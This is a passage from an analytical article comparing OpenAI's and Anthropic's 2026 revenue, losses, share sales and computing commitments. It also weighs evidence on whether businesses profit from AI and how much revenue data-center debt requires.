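OpenAI had about $50 billion of annualized revenue at the end of September 2026. It was still losing money and expected to spend over $25 billion during the year on the computing work of training new models, which comes before anyone pays to use them. Osmonbekov reports that Hock Tan saw the revenue as a sign of a workable business model but not a guarantee of profit. "It doesn't tell anything at this point", Tan said, except that frontier models could bring in a lot more revenue.

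The figure was also disappointing because it was $20 billion lower than the one OpenAI had given investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

OpenAI's actual revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that pace. This is compatible with the annualized figure of $50 billion if sales rose quickly during the quarter. For example, sales of $2.5 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September add up to $10 billion, and twelve months like September would bring in about $50 billion. But the annualized figure also involves some guesswork, because OpenAI combines its subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

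OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% from the second quarter to the third, but its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). By that measure, it lost $1.09 for each dollar of sales, down from $1.50 the quarter before. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which uses no cash but dilutes existing owners. Including it, the third-quarter loss was $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of sales.

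Tan blamed the losses on training, but training seems to explain only part of them. At $25 billion a year, training would cost $12.5 billion over two quarters, about 60% of the $21 billion that OpenAI lost in the second and third quarters on the adjusted measure. Either training has become much more expensive than OpenAI expected, or the company would lose money even without it.

Growth then stopped. Annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below OpenAI's own target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Forlini relays a Wall Street Journal report that attributes this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue will still be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. The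 quarterly result could therefore look healthy even though sales stopped growing in September.

### What Anthropic's profit measures leave out

Anthropic's gross margin is above 80%, according to a Financial Times report that Deutscher cites. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so $100 of sales costs Anthropic less than $20 to deliver. But the figure excludes training costs and the revenue Anthropic shares with partners who help sell its models.

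Anthropic's share-sale prospectus shows that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, on computing and infrastructure (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). At a gross margin of 80%, serving customers would have cost about $3.3 billion. Most of the other $5.7 billion presumably went to training and research.

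Leaving out training costs makes sense for judging whether Anthropic earns money on each sale, but less sense for judging whether it can repay investors, because a lab that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model.

Anthropic also reports adjusted operating income, which was $1.62 billion in the first half of the year and $2.46 billion in the third quarter. This measure deducts training costs but not pay in shares or non-cash donations to charity. Under standard accounting, Anthropic had operating losses of $693 million and $567 million in those periods.

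Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*. It returned to a loss in the third quarter because it paid more for short-term computing capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). In its prospectus, the company says it has sometimes wanted more computing power than cloud providers would supply. Like Alphabet, it seems to have had the money and paid extra because capacity was scarce.

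The much larger net losses, $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, are mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. The notes become more valuable when the company does, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss even though it pays out no money.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier. The company calculates this by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. So an extra $500 million in usage fees over those four weeks raises the annualized figure by $6.5 billion, even if customers cut back the month after. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

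The table compares the two labs, in billions of dollars.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q3 2026 | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating result, Q3 | −10.9 | +2.5 |
| Operating result including pay in shares, Q3 | −13.5 | −0.6 |
| Latest annualized revenue | About 50 (end of November) | About 81 (end of October) |
| Cash and similar assets | About 130 | About 200, expected after its share sale |
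| Spending commitments | About 750 | About 895 |

### Anthropic's record share sale and OpenAI's unfinished one

Both labs asked investors for money in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first public share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It charged $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading, even though US stock indexes hit seven-month lows.

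OpenAI sought much less money and had more trouble raising it. In September it planned to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors were less interested than it had hoped, so it lowered the target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it had not completed the deal by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI now plans to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027.

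The difference in how investors treated Anthropic and OpenAI is the best evidence that doubtful returns cause at least part of the shortage. Investors had over $80 billion available for Anthropic in the same weeks that they hesitated over $20 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic was losing about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI was losing $1.35. OpenAI was also asking a higher price relative to revenue, despite being a weaker business. Its target valuation was 25 times its annualized revenue, while Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion was between 18 and 19 times.

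The difference could have other causes. Anthropic's investors, unlike OpenAI's, could read a filing of about 400 pages and can sell their shares on any trading day.

Investors' opinion of Anthropic has also been unstable. Its shares fell below $83 on 24 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*), but they were 45% above that price on 4 December, at about $120, according to Forlini. If both are right, the company's value rose by almost half in ten days. A lab that has to sell shares in a bad week could raise far less than one that can wait.

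Lenders earn only the agreed interest, however well a lab does. This helps explain why banks wanted Broadcom's backing for Anthropic's chips, while shareholders bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's stock weeks later without such protection.

OpenAI was not short of cash in early December either. It expected to use up $45 billion during 2026, and its $130 billion would last almost three years at that rate, but its commitments are the bigger problem.

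### Commitments compared with sales

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. Of that, $70 billion is due before September 2027 and about half of the total is due before the end of 2030, which leaves roughly $380 billion due between those dates, or about $115 billion a year. If computing continues to take 55% of revenue, Anthropic will need sales of about $210 billion a year in that period, 2.6 times its October pace. Its sales grew by a much larger multiple in the past year, but from a far smaller base.

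Its expected $200 billion of cash would cover the payments due before September 2027 and about another year of payments after that, even if it had no sales.

OpenAI has less cash and lower sales. It has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). Spread evenly over three or four years, that would be $190 billion to $250 billion a year, four or five times its present revenue.

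The labs' customers have made far fewer commitments than the labs have. Usage fees provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and much of its revenue comes from customers without long-term commitments. A customer can stop paying within weeks, while Anthropic may have to pay for years for capacity it doesn't use, such as the Broadcom chips it is leasing for five years. According to Franzen, the $125.2 billion rent for those chips excludes interest, so Anthropic will owe more than that. The earlier rough estimate of just under 9% interest on the chip debt is unreliable because it treated the $125.2 billion as including interest.

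This mismatch gives lenders reason to be cautious even when current sales are excellent. They need to know whether customers will still be paying in 2030, which depends on whether AI is worth the money to those customers.

### Whether business customers get their money back

Hock Tan doubts that AI labs and their customers earn enough to attract the money, at least so far. "Most companies out there cannot find any return on investment", he said in Singapore, according to Tan and Tan. He thought that companies had adopted AI in some form but that their uses were "subtle" and did not necessarily raise productivity. He compared them to a child who spends $10 at a game arcade in ten minutes and learns nothing. He also said that a sizable part of the labs' business revenue comes from pilot projects, Deutscher reports. A company pays for a pilot to find out whether a tool is useful, and may cancel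 it afterward.

The broadest survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), mostly supports Tan. It covered almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Still, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

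A better-known figure provides weaker support. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, based on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. It also reported that 60% of organizations had evaluated a custom business tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% were using one regularly. Most of the 95% had therefore never piloted such a tool, and about a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot went on to regular use.

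Researchers who measure output directly tend to find gains from AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. They compared agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it, and found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced agents.

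In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta, Pál and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Productive firms may adopt AI sooner, which would make AI look more useful than it is. To reduce this problem, they predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. They estimated that AI raised output per worker by 4%.

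These results conflict less than they seem to. If an AI assistant makes support staff 15% more productive, and support staff are 5% of a company's workforce, the company's overall productivity rises by about 0.75%. An executive might easily miss a gain that small among everything else that changed in three years.

Workers may also save time without producing more. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records. They found that AI chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but they found no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

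The return on investment also depends on what companies spend to become more productive. A company that gains $4 million from AI comes out $3 million ahead if the software, training and reorganization cost $1 million, but loses $2 million if they cost $6 million. None of these studies establishes what typical companies paid for their gains.

Tan's claim that most companies find no return was therefore a fair summary of what executives reported in early 2026, but probably too strong as a statement about AI's actual effects. It may also be out of date, because the data behind these studies come mostly from before 2026 and the support staff used a system several generations old. AI agents that can do long tasks may pay off more often, or they may cost so much more to run that they don't.

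Customer spending provides more recent evidence. More than 11,900 customers were paying Anthropic at least $100,000 by September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. About 250 had each spent at least $10 million over twelve months, which is a lot to spend on a trial. Managers can misjudge what they buy, but it seems unlikely that so many would increase their spending this much without seeing any benefit.

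OpenAI's customers, by contrast, did not increase their spending as much as the company expected in October and November. Tan's account of pilot projects could explain that, but so could a switch to competitors.

### Cheaper Chinese models

Lip-Bu Tan described another threat to the labs' income. He said in Singapore that Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM charge less per token and are spreading "very fast", according to 龙. (Labs usually charge by the token, a short piece of text.) He considers these models "good enough" for some purposes. A company that uses AI to sort invoices, for example, may not need to pay for the most capable model.

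The competition already seems to affect the American labs. The Straits Times links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to cheaper models, many of them Chinese. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, as The Straits Times notes in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though the cuts may have been a response to Anthropic as much as to Chinese labs.

A price cut reduces gross profit by a larger percentage than it reduces revenue. Suppose a lab spends $20 to serve $100 of sales, a gross margin of 80%. If it cuts prices by 30% and customers use the same amount, revenue falls to $70, and the amount left for training, staff and investors falls from $80 to $50, or by almost 38%. To get back to $80, the lab has to sell 60% more AI at the lower price. That takes 60% more computing power unless the lab finds a more efficient way to run its models.

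Lower prices can therefore make data centers busier while making the labs that rent them less able to pay. Chips could remain scarce as lenders become more nervous, which would bring about the situation Hock Tan warned about without a fall in AI use.

Lenders would respond by counting on less income. In the earlier loan example, a cut in expected income from $30 to $25 a year reduced a $100 loan to about $83. The owner of general-purpose chips has some protection, because the operator of a cheap model also needs computing power and could become the next tenant. A lender who depends on rent from a single lab with expensive models has less protection.

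### The revenue that one data center needs

The earlier example of a $10 billion data center can also show how much AI its tenant has to sell. The owner again pays off $6 billion of chips over five years and the other $4 billion over 20, here at 8% interest. Lenders require the owner's income after running costs to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments. The running costs are a guess. The tenant is a lab that spends 55% of its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026.

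| Item | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Loan payments for chips | 1.50 |
| Loan payments for buildings and other equipment | 0.41 |
| Extra income that lenders require | 0.57 |
| Electricity, staff and maintenance | 0.30 |
| Rent the lab has to pay | 2.78 |
| Sales the lab needs | 5.1 |

The lab therefore needs yearly sales equal to about half the data center's cost. At 5% interest, it would need $4.6 billion a year. If the rate stayed at 8% but the chips lasted only four years, it would need $5.8 billion a year.

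Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of up to $740 billion for 2026. By the same ratio, the industry's AI sales would have to reach roughly $375 billion a year to repay all of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $131 billion of annualized revenue. This comparison overstates the gap, since the four companies also use their data centers for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, and other companies sell AI as well.

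However, the sales needed grow with each year of construction. If the four spent $740 billion a year for five years, they would be paying for five sets of chips at once and would need sales of about $1.9 trillion a year, or roughly 1.5% of world output. That is slightly more than the 1.4% productivity gain that executives expected from AI over three years. If they are right and their companies are typical, AI sellers would have to capture the entire gain to justify that much building. Income from consumers and advertisers would help, and executives may be underestimating AI. But no customer would willingly pay as much for a tool as they gain from it, so investors who fund construction on this scale are betting on much larger gains than those executives foresaw.

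### Slow adoption or stalled models

Hock Tan thought demand for computing could weaken if AI adoption was slow or models stopped improving. Lip-Bu Tan expected no significant slowdown for two or three years. He thought growth after that would depend on whether businesses used AI and could measure an economic benefit.

If OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout October while Anthropic's rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, their combined revenue grew by 8% in a month. OpenAI's flat sales are therefore probably not an early sign of slow adoption. Some of its customers may have moved to Anthropic. A better sign of slow adoption would be several labs missing their targets in the same quarter, despite lower prices.

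Investors reacted to OpenAI's news as if it affected the whole industry. On 4 December, shares of CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's suppliers, fell by 12%. Nvidia's shares fell by 8%, though its own troubles probably contributed. A lower share price makes it more expensive for CoreWeave to raise money for its next data center, even if Anthropic would gladly rent it. Weak sales at one lab can therefore reduce the capital available to builders who still have customers.

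If AI progress stalled, labs could save much of what they spend on training, which might make OpenAI profitable sooner. But they would also need fewer chips, and the cheaper labs would have time to catch up, so prices would probably fall. Some of the testers who disliked GPT-6.2 preferred a competitor's model, so its reception isn't evidence of such a stall. But it does show how quickly a lab's growth can stop after one disappointing release. A chip loan lasts about five years, long enough for a lab to release many more models, so the lender is relying on customers to like most of them.
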